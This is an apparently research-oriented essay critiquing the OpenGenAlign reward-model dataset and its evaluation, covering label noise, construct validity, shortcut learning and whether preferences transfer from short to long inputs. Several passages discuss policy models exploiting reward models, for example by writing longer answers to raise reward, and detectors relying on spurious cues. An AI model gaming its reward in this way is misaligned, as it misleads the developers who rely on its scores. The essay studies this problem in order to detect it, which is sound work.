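A developer could fix this by including the criteria in the reward model's input and labelling some pairs twice, under different priorities. In the Harrowby example, summary A is better if faithfulness comes first, but summary B, despite its invented cause, may be better if the reader wants leads to follow up. Training on both versions would teach the reward model to use the criteria, just as Pitis and colleagues' reversed pairs reward a model for using the context.

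### An input without the answer

Sometimes the best answer is that the document doesn't say. OpenGenAlign's criteria can handle this in principle. If the passages don't give the height of a dam and one answer invents a figure, the faithfulness criterion favours the answer that admits the gap. But for completeness, o3 must check how fully each response answers the question, and admitting the gap doesn't answer it at all. A judge that weighs the two criteria against each other could prefer either answer.

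Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many WebGLM questions lack an answer in their passages, and they did not add any such questions on purpose. The Yelp records may supply a few small examples. Niu and colleagues found that some models treated an empty field as a "no", so they said a restaurant had no outdoor seating when its record left that field blank. Niu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination. A reward model could learn to penalize this error from pairs that contain it, provided that o3 noticed the error too.

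Benchmarks that test this ability include cases where the answer is missing. In *RAGTruth*'s terms, this is a question of faithfulness, and *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) treats it as one. It prompts models to answer only from the supplied context and to output "I don't know" if the context is insufficient. An AI judge sorts the responses into three groups, presumably "I don't know", correct and wrong.

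*Expect the Unexpected* (2025) tests models on long financial documents. In some cases, models should answer despite a problem such as a misspelled question or scanned text. In others, they should decline because the document is missing, as after a failed upload, or is the wrong one. Almost all models declined more reliably when they had the wrong document than when they had none, which is surprising because a missing document should be easier to notice. The best model scored 0.80 for context grounding. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

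Both cases are easier for a judge than a document that looks as if it should contain the answer but doesn't. A document on the wrong subject is easy to recognise. If a 200-page annual report gives the revenue of every division except the one in the question, the judge has to check every page to be sure the answer is missing. The AI judge in *Expect the Unexpected* didn't have to do this because it received a reference solution and the relevant quotations instead of the full document. The paper's justification is that this avoids the effects of length and makes it possible to use a weaker judge. This method works for unanswerable questions because the benchmark's makers know which ones they made unanswerable, but a reward model that scores answers to a real user's question doesn't have that information.

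As with pairs made from damaged inputs, a reward model needs some training pairs in which the chosen answer admits ignorance and some in which the rejected answer does. Otherwise, a policy model trained with it could learn to answer every question, even when the document doesn't contain the answer. Sorting OpenGenAlign's 33,000 chosen and 33,000 rejected answers into the same three groups as *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* would show how often each case occurs.

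### Sources that disagree

Of the three datasets, only WebGLM regularly supplies several documents, so it is the only one in which documents can contradict each other. Suppose one web page dates a bridge's opening to 1931 and another to 1933. One answer gives 1931, a second gives 1933, and a third gives both dates and points out the disagreement.

The criteria don't clearly settle which answer is best. An answer must contain only what the passages support, and the first two both meet this requirement. The third is the most useful to a reader who needs the right date and would probably be judged the most complete, though it is also the longest. An answer should also follow its source even when the source conflicts with the model's own knowledge, but this rule doesn't help when two sources contradict each other. The prompt for o3 doesn't mention contradictory sources.

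A good judge would ask why the sources differ. One page may be a newspaper report from the week of the opening and the other a tourist site. Or one figure may have been right in 2015 and the other right today, in which case the judge should accept only the newer page's figure. Training a model to stick to the supplied material doesn't teach it to judge sources in this way, and a task with only one article or record has no differing sources to compare.

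RAG-RewardBench (2024) and ContextualJudgeBench (2025) both test AI judges on answers to supplied material. Zhang and colleagues cite the first, which exposed the limits of general reward models on retrieval-based question answering. Testing a reward model trained on the three tasks against both benchmarks would show more directly whether those tasks cover long-context judgements than testing it again on held-out pairs from WebGLM, Yelp and XSum.

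### Whether skill at one task predicts skill at another

If the three tasks require the same underlying judgement, a model that does well at one should do well at the others. The *RAGTruth* counts allow a rough test of this for models that write answers. The table gives the share of each model's answers that contained at least one hallucination.

| Model | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarisation |
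|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 26% | 6% |
| Llama-2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% |
| Llama-2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% |
| Llama-2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tasks order the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

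A ρ of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For question answering and summarisation, the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48 / 210, or 0.77. It is also 0.77 for question answering and data-to-text, and 0.83 for data-to-text and summarisation.

That apparent support for the argument comes mostly from the gap between OpenAI's two models and the other four. Among those four, Mistral's model has the second-lowest rate in question answering and by far the highest in summarisation.

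More importantly, these figures measure how well models do the tasks. Even a strong correlation between tasks across policy models can't establish that *judging* the tasks takes the same skill. A model may write faithful summaries because it copies cautiously, and still be unable to spot an invented detail in someone else's summary.

Zhang and colleagues' results for existing reward models are more relevant to judging. Across eight of these models, the rank correlations are much lower, at 0.30 between question answering and data-to-text, 0.36 between data-to-text and summarisation, and 0.41 between question answering and summarisation. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B ties for second on Yelp and comes last on XSum, while the 8-billion-parameter GRM comes last on WebGLM and second on XSum.

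These results don't establish whether judging is one common skill or a separate skill for each task. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The models also have similar accuracy on XSum, from 67.6% to 74.0%, and each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a different sample of pairs could easily change their ranking. A better test would include forty or fifty reward models, some of them much weaker than these.

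### The argument turned on itself

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the same results that training data from the domain itself are essential. Many of the existing reward models were more than 90% accurate on chat, safety and reasoning, but all of them scored below 80% on the three tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to poor generalisation from reasoning tasks, but part of it must come from errors in o3-mini's labels.

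If Zhang and colleagues are right that a reward model's skill transfers badly to the three tasks, they can't easily assume that it transfers well from those tasks to others. A reward model that has learned to judge restaurant descriptions may generalise just as poorly to agent logs or codebases, in which case those domains would need their own data.

One reply is that older reward models learned mostly from prompts without source material, so they had little practice checking answers against a source. The step from no source to a source may be much bigger than the step from one kind of source to another. UltraRM-13b offers some support for this. It is mediocre on reasoning and safety but good at assessing helpfulness and instruction-following, and it came at or near the top on the three tasks. Transfer seems to depend more on how similar the judgements are than on how strong a reward model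 is overall. If so, OpenGenAlign should help most with tasks most like its own, such as reports, minutes and product specifications, and least with long conversations and agents.

Zhang and colleagues found that one reward model can learn all three tasks together, but joint training doesn't test transfer because the model sees examples of every task before the test. A transfer test could leave out XSum, training one reward model on the 22,000 pairs from WebGLM and Yelp and another on 22,000 pairs drawn equally from all three datasets, then comparing them on the XSum test. If the model trained without XSum did about as well, that would be the first real support for the claim that the tasks share judgements. If it did much worse, there would be little reason to expect better results on agent logs, which have far less in common with the three tasks than the tasks have with each other. With 500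 test pairs, the comparison could miss a drop of less than about 4 points, but a drop that small would hardly matter to the argument.

A developer may not need the three tasks to cover long-context judgements on their own. Zhang and colleagues also combined OpenGenAlign with reward data from other domains and report better performance. In such a mix, the developer only needs OpenGenAlign for training the reward model to check answers against short sources, and can use other data for the rest.

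Developers could also apply the recipe beyond the three tasks, to short contracts with their amendments, brief agent logs, and chats in which the user changes their mind, as long as somebody checks that o3 reads the amendment.

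## What success on the proxy tasks shows

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the 33,000 OpenGenAlign pairs, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, and it did well on every test they ran. They conclude that it judges long-context answers better than existing reward models, makes policy models write better ones and generalises to other datasets, and that the pairs are a useful addition to general preference data. There is little reason to doubt the scores, but each conclusion goes further than its score supports, in some cases much further.

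### From a score to a conclusion

Validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a benchmark score, not of the benchmark itself. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends that researchers first state exactly what they want to infer from the score, then specify the conditions that would make the inference sound.

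On this view, high accuracy on OpenGenAlign's test pairs is strong evidence that a reward model can predict o3's verdicts on short articles and restaurant records, but weak evidence that a lawyer could trust the same model with a 200-page contract.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for the validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Benchmark designers often chose data for convenience. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% took some. To illustrate the risk, the reviewers describe a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers. Short BBC articles have a similar limitation as a test of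 long-context judgement, because the model never has to locate the main finding deep in a long document.

### Predicting o3's verdicts

The first conclusion depends on accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the answer o3 chose. The results below come from the third version of the dataset. The second version used o3-mini's labels and a partly different set of existing reward models.

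| Accuracy or agreement with o3 | WebGLM | Yelp | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of eight existing reward models | 64.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| Strongest of eight existing reward models | 70.0% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| Reward model trained on OpenGenAlign | 80.2% | 92.0% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Human annotators, on 300 other pairs | 77% | 83% | 82% | 81% |

With 1,500 test pairs, the trained model's 85.9% accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so its 7.8-point lead over the best existing model is not due to chance. But much of the lead comes from the fact that it was trained on 33,000 examples of o3's preferences under the test conditions, while the existing models were trained on none. The training and test pairs share a judge, a set of instructions, three source datasets and a pool of twelve models.

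The last row of the table is a little worrying because the reward model matches o3 more often than the annotators do on all three tasks. On Yelp the gap is nine points, slightly more than sampling error would explain. Human verdicts may be noisier than a model's, or the reward model may have learned tendencies of o3's that the annotators don't share.

### From o3 to people

A developer presumably wants a reward model that agrees with people, and o3 is only a stand-in for them. The accuracy figure and the human check together put limits on that agreement. The reward model departs from o3 on 14.1% of pairs, and o3 departs from the annotators on 19%. Let k be the share of pairs on which both happen. There are only two answers to choose from, so on those pairs the reward model ends up with the annotators' choice, and

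agreement with people = 1 − 0.141 − 0.19 + 2k = 0.669 + 2k

If the two kinds of departure never coincide, k is 0 and the reward model agrees with people 67% of the time. If they are independent, k is 0.141 × 0.19, or about 0.027, and agreement is 72%. If every departure from o3 corrects one of o3's mistakes, k is 0.141 and agreement is 95%.

It is hard to say which is closest. Close pairs would push agreement above 72%, because both o3 and the reward model are most likely to waver on them, so their departures would coincide more often than independence implies. Shared biases, such as a preference for long summaries, would push it below 72%, because the two would make the same mistakes and k would shrink.

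The best existing reward model disagrees with o3 on 21.9% of pairs. The same calculation puts its agreement with people between 59% and 97%, or at 67% if the disagreements are independent. The trained model's entire range falls within that range. The trained model seems likely to agree with people more often, but the published figures don't establish this.

The two rates also come from different samples (the 1,500 test pairs and a random 300 that people judged), but the calculation treats them as if they described the same pairs. Sampling error in the 81% alone could put the independent estimate anywhere from 69% to 75%.

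Zhang and colleagues could narrow these wide ranges with the human verdicts they already have on 300 pairs. They could score those pairs with both reward models and count how often each model agrees with the annotators. They would have to leave out any pair also in the training set. This would need no new annotation and very little computing.

### Whether the three scores measure one thing

An average of three tasks is easiest to interpret if the tasks measure the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a classic way to check this. Tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and those rankings should agree less with rankings from tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity).

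The eight existing reward models allow a rough version of both checks. With o3's labels, the rank correlation between their question answering and summarisation scores is 0.83, which is unlikely to arise by chance. It is 0.32 between question answering and data-to-text, and −0.02 between data-to-text and summarisation. Judging restaurant descriptions therefore looks like a different ability from the other two. The earlier o3-mini labels gave 0.41, 0.30 and 0.36 for the same pairs, so the pattern is not stable. Until someone tests more models, the three separate scores are more informative than their average.

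The second check compares OpenGenAlign with RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues stress that a high score on RewardBench does not guarantee a high score on OpenGenAlign, and the rank correlation across the eight models is only 0.11. But the low correlation is almost entirely due to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which ranks last on RewardBench and first on OpenGenAlign. Without that model, the correlation is 0.66. This weakens the evidence that OpenGenAlign measures something distinct from general reward-model quality.

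### Better answers after training

For the second conclusion, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train two policy models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, once with their own reward model and once with a baseline. The baseline was RM-RB2, the strongest existing reward model on their test. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had trained it for *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. A judge then compared each policy's answers from before and after training. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the answer from after training, so 50% means no improvement.

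| Policy model | Reward model used in PPO | Win rate, new reward model as judge | Win rate, o3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenGenAlign | 90.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Baseline | 78.3% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | OpenGenAlign | 88.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Baseline | 77.3% | 71.6% |

The first column of win rates deserves little weight because some of these rates come from a reward model judging a policy that PPO trained to increase that model's reward. There is no clear sign that the policy learned to exploit the reward model, which might appear as a much higher win rate under the reward model than under o3. For the 8B model, that gap is only 2.8 points, smaller than the 6.4 points for the policy trained with the baseline. The policy also had little time to learn to exploit the reward model, since training lasted 20 steps for the 8B model and 30 for the 3B model,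 with a batch size of 512.

Longer training could give a different result. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how this can happen in a toy setting, where actions are points on a plane and the true reward of every point is known. The reward model was accurate for the points that the initial policy tended to choose. As training moved the policy away from those points, the model's accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

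The table also doesn't directly compare the policies trained with the two reward models, which is the comparison that matters most to someone choosing between those reward models. If o3's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, its win rates would imply that it prefers the OpenGenAlign-trained policy to the baseline-trained one about 74% of the time at 8B and about 63% at 3B. Running the comparison would be better than estimating its result.

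### One judge at both ends

o3 labelled the pairs, the pairs trained the reward model, and the reward model trained the policy. o3 then judged the policy's answers by the same criteria. Suppose o3 likes answers that restate the question, and readers don't care either way. The reward model learns to reward restating, the policy learns to restate, and o3 reports an improvement that no reader would notice. The baseline reward model learned from other data, so its policy gets no such help.

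The win rates suggest that o3's verdicts differ from people's by more than random error. If o3 had an 81% chance of matching the human verdict on any pair, it would prefer the new answers at most 81% of the time, even if people always preferred them. Yet it preferred the 8B policy's new answers 87.7% of the time. So either o3 agrees with people more often on these pairs than on the 300 in the human check, perhaps because the improvements are obvious, or it favours the new answers for reasons that people don't share.

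Training on OpenGenAlign quite likely improved the 8B model's answers by human standards too. If o3 still agrees with people on 81% of these pairs, then people prefer the new answers in at least about 69% of cases (87.7 minus 19), even if o3 preferred the new answer in every disagreement. Agreement would have to drop to about 62% before people could be indifferent between the old and new answers.

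The advantage over the baseline is much less certain. By the same reasoning, people would prefer the baseline-trained policy's answers to the original ones in anywhere from 53% to 91% of cases. That range overlaps heavily with the 69% to 100% for the policy trained with the new reward model.

Human evaluation would settle this. Annotators would see the source and one answer from each trained policy, without knowing which policy produced which answer. At a true preference rate of 74%, 300 comparisons would give a margin of error of about 5 points, more than enough to distinguish a real advantage from none. Judging each pair once would take 50 hours at the ten minutes per comparison that Nakano and colleagues' labelers took. If the annotators also marked unsupported statements, as was done for *RAGTruth*, the results would show whether the new policy's answers contain fewer of them or only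 read better.

A cheaper improvement is to use a judge that had no part in the training. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains generative reward models using human critiques, does this in its policy experiments. The policies share the same prompts, starting point and settings, differing only in the reward model, and evaluators independent of all the reward models assess the results. This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because a different AI judge could still share some of o3's preferences.

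### Transfer to other questions

HotpotQA and MuSiQue are question-answering datasets whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on these datasets is their least circular, because they used neither for training and the scores depend on known answers rather than o3's judgments.

| Policy model and dataset | One answer | Best of four, chosen by the reward model | One answer after PPO |
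|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 38.3 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 14.6 | 24.9 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | 28.5 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MuSiQue | 8.7 | 15.0 | 15.3 |

Picking one of four answers at random would score the same on average as generating only one. Picking with the reward model clearly does better, and it raises the 8B model's MuSiQue score by about 70%. The PPO-trained policies improved by similar amounts with a single answer, so the training helped on tasks beyond the three datasets it used.

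It is harder to say what the reward models learned, because the experiment doesn't compare them with any other way of choosing among the four answers. One such comparison is a majority vote, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model. The RM-RB2 baseline would show whether OpenGenAlign contributed anything beyond what general preference data provide. A rule that always picks the longest answer would also be useful. If the marking gives credit whenever a response contains the correct name, longer responses will get credit more often, and a reward model that favors complete answers will gain points without checking any facts.

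The generalisation shown here is also limited, because both datasets ask questions about supplied passages, as WebGLM does. They also require combining passages, which is a real extension, but an agent's log or a much longer document would be a more demanding test.

### Adding the pairs to other data

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on 50,000 random pairs from a mixture of eight public preference datasets, and another on the same pairs plus OpenGenAlign.

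| Training data | RewardBench average | OpenGenAlign test |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 general pairs | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus OpenGenAlign | 86.1% | 86.0% |

This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because only the data changed. It shows that a developer can add OpenGenAlign's 33,000 pairs about articles, web passages and restaurants to an existing data mixture without making the reward model worse at judging chat, safety and reasoning, at least on RewardBench.

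The gain on RewardBench is too small to support more than that. Most of the 0.7 points come from reasoning, which rose from 90.5% to 92.4%, while the other three categories rose by 0.3 points or less. Each mixture had only one training run, and a second run could easily reverse differences of this size. The second model also had two-thirds more training pairs, so even a gain that held up across runs might come from the extra pairs.

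The 12-point gain on OpenGenAlign's own test is large, but it shows closer agreement with o3 on familiar tasks. Training on OpenGenAlign alone gave 85.9%, so the 50,000 general pairs added almost nothing to the score. Perhaps 33,000 pairs are enough to learn whatever the test measures.

### A shortcut in RAGTruth

High accuracy can come from a pattern unrelated to the intended judgement. One example involves the three task types that OpenGenAlign inherited. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined programs that try to detect hallucinations from a language model's internal activations. The leading method, ReDeEP, measures how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much it relies on stored knowledge. ReDeEP had achieved the best results on *RAGTruth*.

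The researchers compared ReDeEP with a rule that ignores the answer, labeling every description of a business a hallucination and every answer to the other two tasks faithful. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random faithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Llama-2 7B's answers, the rule scored 0.712 and the two variants of ReDeEP scored 0.733 and 0.746.

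The rule works because the tasks have such different hallucination rates. In the test set, they were about 82% for data-to-text, 35% for question answering and 34% for summarisation. The rule therefore flags 54% of all hallucinated answers but only 12% of all faithful ones. For a yes-or-no rule,

AUC = 0.5 + (share of hallucinated answers flagged − share of faithful answers flagged) / 2

which gives 0.71. Within a single task the rule is useless, and ReDeEP was not much better. The variant with the overall score of 0.73 scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summarisation and 0.40 on data-to-text, the last of which is worse than guessing.

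Dubanowska and colleagues suspect that the detectors were responding to JSON, which appears only in the data-to-text prompts. They showed that this is possible, since a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish the JSON task's prompts from the others using Llama-2's activations.

They then trained detectors on one task and tested them on another. A simple logistic regression had an AUC between 0.45 and 0.56 in these transfers. With the same settings, it reached only 0.56 to 0.60 when the training and test tasks matched, so it had little skill to transfer. Detectors trained on *RAGTruth* also performed close to chance on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset with a similar structure. The researchers recommend comparing any new detector with naive rules and testing it on a dataset not used in training.

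OpenGenAlign's reward model can't use this exact shortcut, because a bonus for JSON in the prompt would raise both answers' scores equally. But it could use JSON as a signal for which rule to apply. Suppose the longer description usually wins in Yelp pairs, and the tidier summary usually wins in XSum pairs. The model could then score longer answers higher for Yelp and tidier ones higher for XSum, and do well on both without comparing any answer with its source. Joint training would then have produced a separate shortcut for each of the three tasks rather than a general skill.

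### Controls that would expose shortcuts

Three simple controls would show how much of the 85.9% could come from shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues report none of them, and none appears in the abstract of the 2026 published version.

One check, a version of the removal test, is to train a second reward model on the same pairs with the source material deleted from every prompt. Retraining is fairer than deleting the sources only at test time, because a model trained with them might fail just because the prompts look different from its training data. If the second model reached 80%, nearly all of the test could be passed without the sources. Another check is to give the original model a different restaurant's record, so that neither description matches it. If the model uses the source, its preference for the originally chosen answer should mostly disappear.

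A second control uses nothing but the length of the answers. For each task t, one fits a single number β to the training pairs:

P(A wins) = σ(β_t × (ln length of A − ln length of B))

and predicts the test labels from it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, say that reward models usually favour longer responses, so this is the obvious shortcut to rule out. Yelp is the task to watch. Zhang and colleagues explain their 92.0% there by saying that text is easier to compare with structured data than with other text. But a longer description usually covers more fields of the record, so three fitted numbers might explain much of the same result.

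The third control is the transfer test that leaves one task out of training, with each task taking its turn. Adding the 50,000 general pairs to the training data in every run would give the result a natural scale. A model trained on general pairs alone scores 74.0% on average, and one that has also seen all three tasks scores 86.0%. If the models that had missed a task averaged m% on it, then

share of the gain that transfers = (m − 74.0) / (86.0 − 74.0)

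If m were 80%, half the gain would come from what the tasks have in common and half from training on the particular task. If m were near 74%, OpenGenAlign's reward model would be in much the same position as the hallucination detectors.

### When accuracy predicts a better policy

Even a reward model that uses no shortcuts may not train a policy well. Best-of-N depends directly on ranking, so accuracy should predict its results fairly well, and Malik and colleagues found that it does. In their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which is much harder than choosing between two. A model that ranks the correct answer higher in 86% of pairwise comparisons could rank it above all three wrong answers as little as 58% of the time, if no two of its mistakes fall on the same question.

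For PPO, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy is a helpful signal but not enough to choose one by. Performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the policy were built from different base models, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring reward model on a leaderboard may end up with a worse policy. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem because both of their reward models and both of their policies are Llama models. However, their results don't show how well the reward model would train a Qwen or Mistral policy.

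Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. A reward model that gives every good answer 0.51 and every bad one 0.50 is perfectly accurate, but unless the training algorithm rescales the scores, it gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. Malik and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Noam Razin and others, argue that evaluators should look at the distribution of scores as well as accuracy.

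Razin is also among the researchers who have since questioned whether every ranking error does harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how training shifts probability between answers. In the simplest case they consider, the push that an answer receives is

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

This example uses three kinds of summary of the fire at the Harrowby baths, with invented probabilities and scores. In the last two columns, the reward model wrongly scores the thin summary 0.

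| Summary | Probability | Correct score | Push | Score with the error | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin but faithful | 60% | 0.5 | +0.108 | 0 | −0.012 |
| Invents a cause | 38% | 0 | −0.122 | 0 | −0.008 |
| Complete and faithful | 2% | 1 | +0.014 | 1 | +0.020 |

With correct scores, training mostly raises the probability of the thin summary, because the policy already writes it so often. Shang and colleagues prove that favoring mediocre answers in this way can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. With the error, the reward model gives the thin summary the same score as the one with the invented cause, so its ranking accuracy falls. But now only the complete summary becomes more likely, and its probability rises faster than it did with correct scores.

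The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. The researchers also ran experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, using versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by its expected harm. These versions usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but their correlation with it could still be weak.

They also found that a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never generates has a negligible effect on training. This matters for OpenGenAlign's test, whose pairs include answers from Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. A current policy model will seldom make the same mistakes as those models, so accuracy on such pairs counts towards the 85.9% but matters little for PPO. A developer would learn more from a few hundred pairs in which both answers come from the policy about to be trained.

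The paper's results show that a reward model's accuracy can be only loosely connected to the win rates of the policies it trains. The table gives the OpenGenAlign reward model's advantage over the baseline on both measures, in percentage points, with o3 judging the win rates.

| Task | Accuracy | Win rate, 8B policy | Win rate, 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGLM | 10.2 | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| Yelp | 8.2 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
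| XSum | 5.2 | 13.6 | 12.8 |

The more accurate reward model trained the better policy in all six cases, at least as judged by o3. For the 8B policy, tasks with a larger advantage in accuracy also had a larger advantage in win rate, but for the 3B policy, the task with the smallest advantage in accuracy had the largest advantage in win rate.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a larger comparison, which used reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to train the same policy model with the same method. The largest reward model led to the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat answers. Higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to higher ArenaHard scores, and how easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed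 much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

OpenGenAlign's reward model has 8 billion parameters, near the small end of that range. Zhang and colleagues don't report how long their policies' answers were before and after PPO. Part of the 87.7% could reflect o3's own bias toward longer answers if the answers grew by, say, half. Finding no change in length would rule out the most obvious alternative explanation for the improvement.

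## Whether preferences learned on short inputs carry over to long ones

OpenGenAlign trained its reward model on prompts and answers with a combined length of at most 4,096 tokens. A developer who uses it on a 100,000-token file relies on length transfer, the assumption that a reward model trained on short inputs will judge long ones about as well. The model can process a file that long because its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepts up to 128,000 tokens.

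Tests of reward models mostly suggest that preferences learned on short inputs do not carry over to long ones, but the tests mix length with other factors, which weakens this evidence. In contrast, the Llama and Qwen teams found that short preference pairs preserved or improved their language models' performance on long inputs. Both teams were training policy models, however, so their results are weaker evidence about reward models.

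### Scores below chance

*LongRM* provides the most striking evidence that preferences learned on short inputs don't carry over to long ones. It tested four generative judges on questions about a single document and on synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 pairs in each of seven length groups. Below 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and one was nearly perfect on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems.

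Zero is a strange score for a choice between two answers. A judge that never looked at the document would be right about half the time. The likelier explanation is that Llama-3.3-70B stopped giving usable verdicts. A generative judge has to write its choice in a required format, and a response without a readable choice earns nothing. If v is the share of pairs with a usable verdict and a is the accuracy on those pairs, then

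accuracy = v × a

*To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that one model, d1-ultra, was right on 73.8% of the 151 Long-RewardBench pairs it answered. Its score on all 243 pairs was only 45.9%, about what guessing would give, because the 92 unanswered pairs counted as wrong. Those pairs went unanswered mostly because they were too long for the model's 32,000-token window.

LongRM also attributes many of the low scores to formatting failures and to verdicts that ignored the document, but doesn't report v. A judge that can't produce a verdict is useless in practice, whatever the cause. But a formatting failure is much easier to fix than an inability to find evidence, and it is weak evidence about whether the learned preferences still apply.

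The drop at 4,000 tokens also mostly disappears in the team's results for all seven tasks in Long-RewardBench:

| Accuracy on pairs (%) | Gemma-2-27B-IT | Con-J-Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 44.0 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 58.0 |
| 8K | 13.6 | 55.0 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| 16K | 0 | 27.4 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| 32K | 0 | 16.8 | 32.8 | 56.0 |
| 64K | 0 | 19.0 | 45.7 | 59.0 |
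| 128K | 0 | 0.8 | 36.5 | 57.0 |

Gemma 2 has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so its scores of zero are unsurprising. Selene-Mini's base model accepts long inputs, but according to the team, nobody had trained Selene-Mini itself to judge them. Its 57% accuracy is close to guessing, but it is already poor at 4,000 tokens and barely changes as inputs get longer.

### Stretching the context window

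Developers can try to extend a reward model's short context window. Most current language models encode a token's position as a set of rotation angles, and positions beyond the training length produce angles that did not occur in training. Position interpolation scales positions down to fit the range used in training. To extend a window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, it treats position 100,000 roughly as if it were 25,000. This requires no further training, but it can make tokens in a short prompt appear closer together than they did in training.

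LongRM tested YaRN, a refined version of interpolation, on the judge Con-J-Qwen2-7B, and separately tested fine-tuning it on long inputs. Both methods improved the judge somewhat on long inputs but made it significantly worse on RewardBench, whose prompts are short. The fine-tuning may not have been a fair test, because the paper's appendix describes bringing examples to the target length by cutting them or adding blank padding, and blank padding contains nothing to search through.

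Adapting language models to long inputs can similarly reduce their performance on short tasks. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that changing the position encoding of Llama-3-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 44.7 to 40.1. The score was 40.6 after fine-tuning on an existing mixture of long texts.

Later work suggests that training on long inputs need not reduce performance on short ones. In *LongPO* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning and DPO on long inputs noticeably reduced a Mistral model's short-input performance, but a version of DPO with a constraint based on the model's short-input behaviour kept its general-knowledge score at about the original level (59.99, against 59.15 before training). Zhang, Hou and colleagues mixed long and short pairs for DPO, and the resulting model did about as well on short instructions as one trained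 only on short pairs. These were policy models, but LongRM also mixes many short pairs into its reward-model training, and three of its four generative models kept or improved their RewardBench scores.

### What LongRM's training changed

The LongRM team trained those four generative models, plus two scalar reward models, which output a number. The pairs-only column below weights each of the seven tasks by its number of pairs.

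| Model | Overall score | Pairs only | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 → 43.7 | 40 → 59 | 84.4 → 84.3 |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 → 37.8 | 57 → 63 | 82.1 → 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.0 → 40.5 | 47 → 60 | 70.6 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 → 43.9 | 41 → 61 | 81.5 → 78.1 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B (scalar) | 47.6 → 50.5 | 56 → 59 | Not reported |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 50.1 → 52.4 | 72 → 72 | Not reported |

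The overall score is hard to interpret because it combines pairs with rankings of two to four answers. The team puts chance at 37.5, which assumes that a ranking counts only if it is completely correct. But the appendix describes giving credit for each answer in its correct position. Guessing would then score 33.3% on three answers, 25% on four, and about 43.4 overall, almost the same as the trained Qwen3-8B's 43.9. The untrained GRM scored 33.6% and 24.7% on those rankings, so close to guessing under the second method that this may be how they were scored. Accuracy on pairs is the same under either method.

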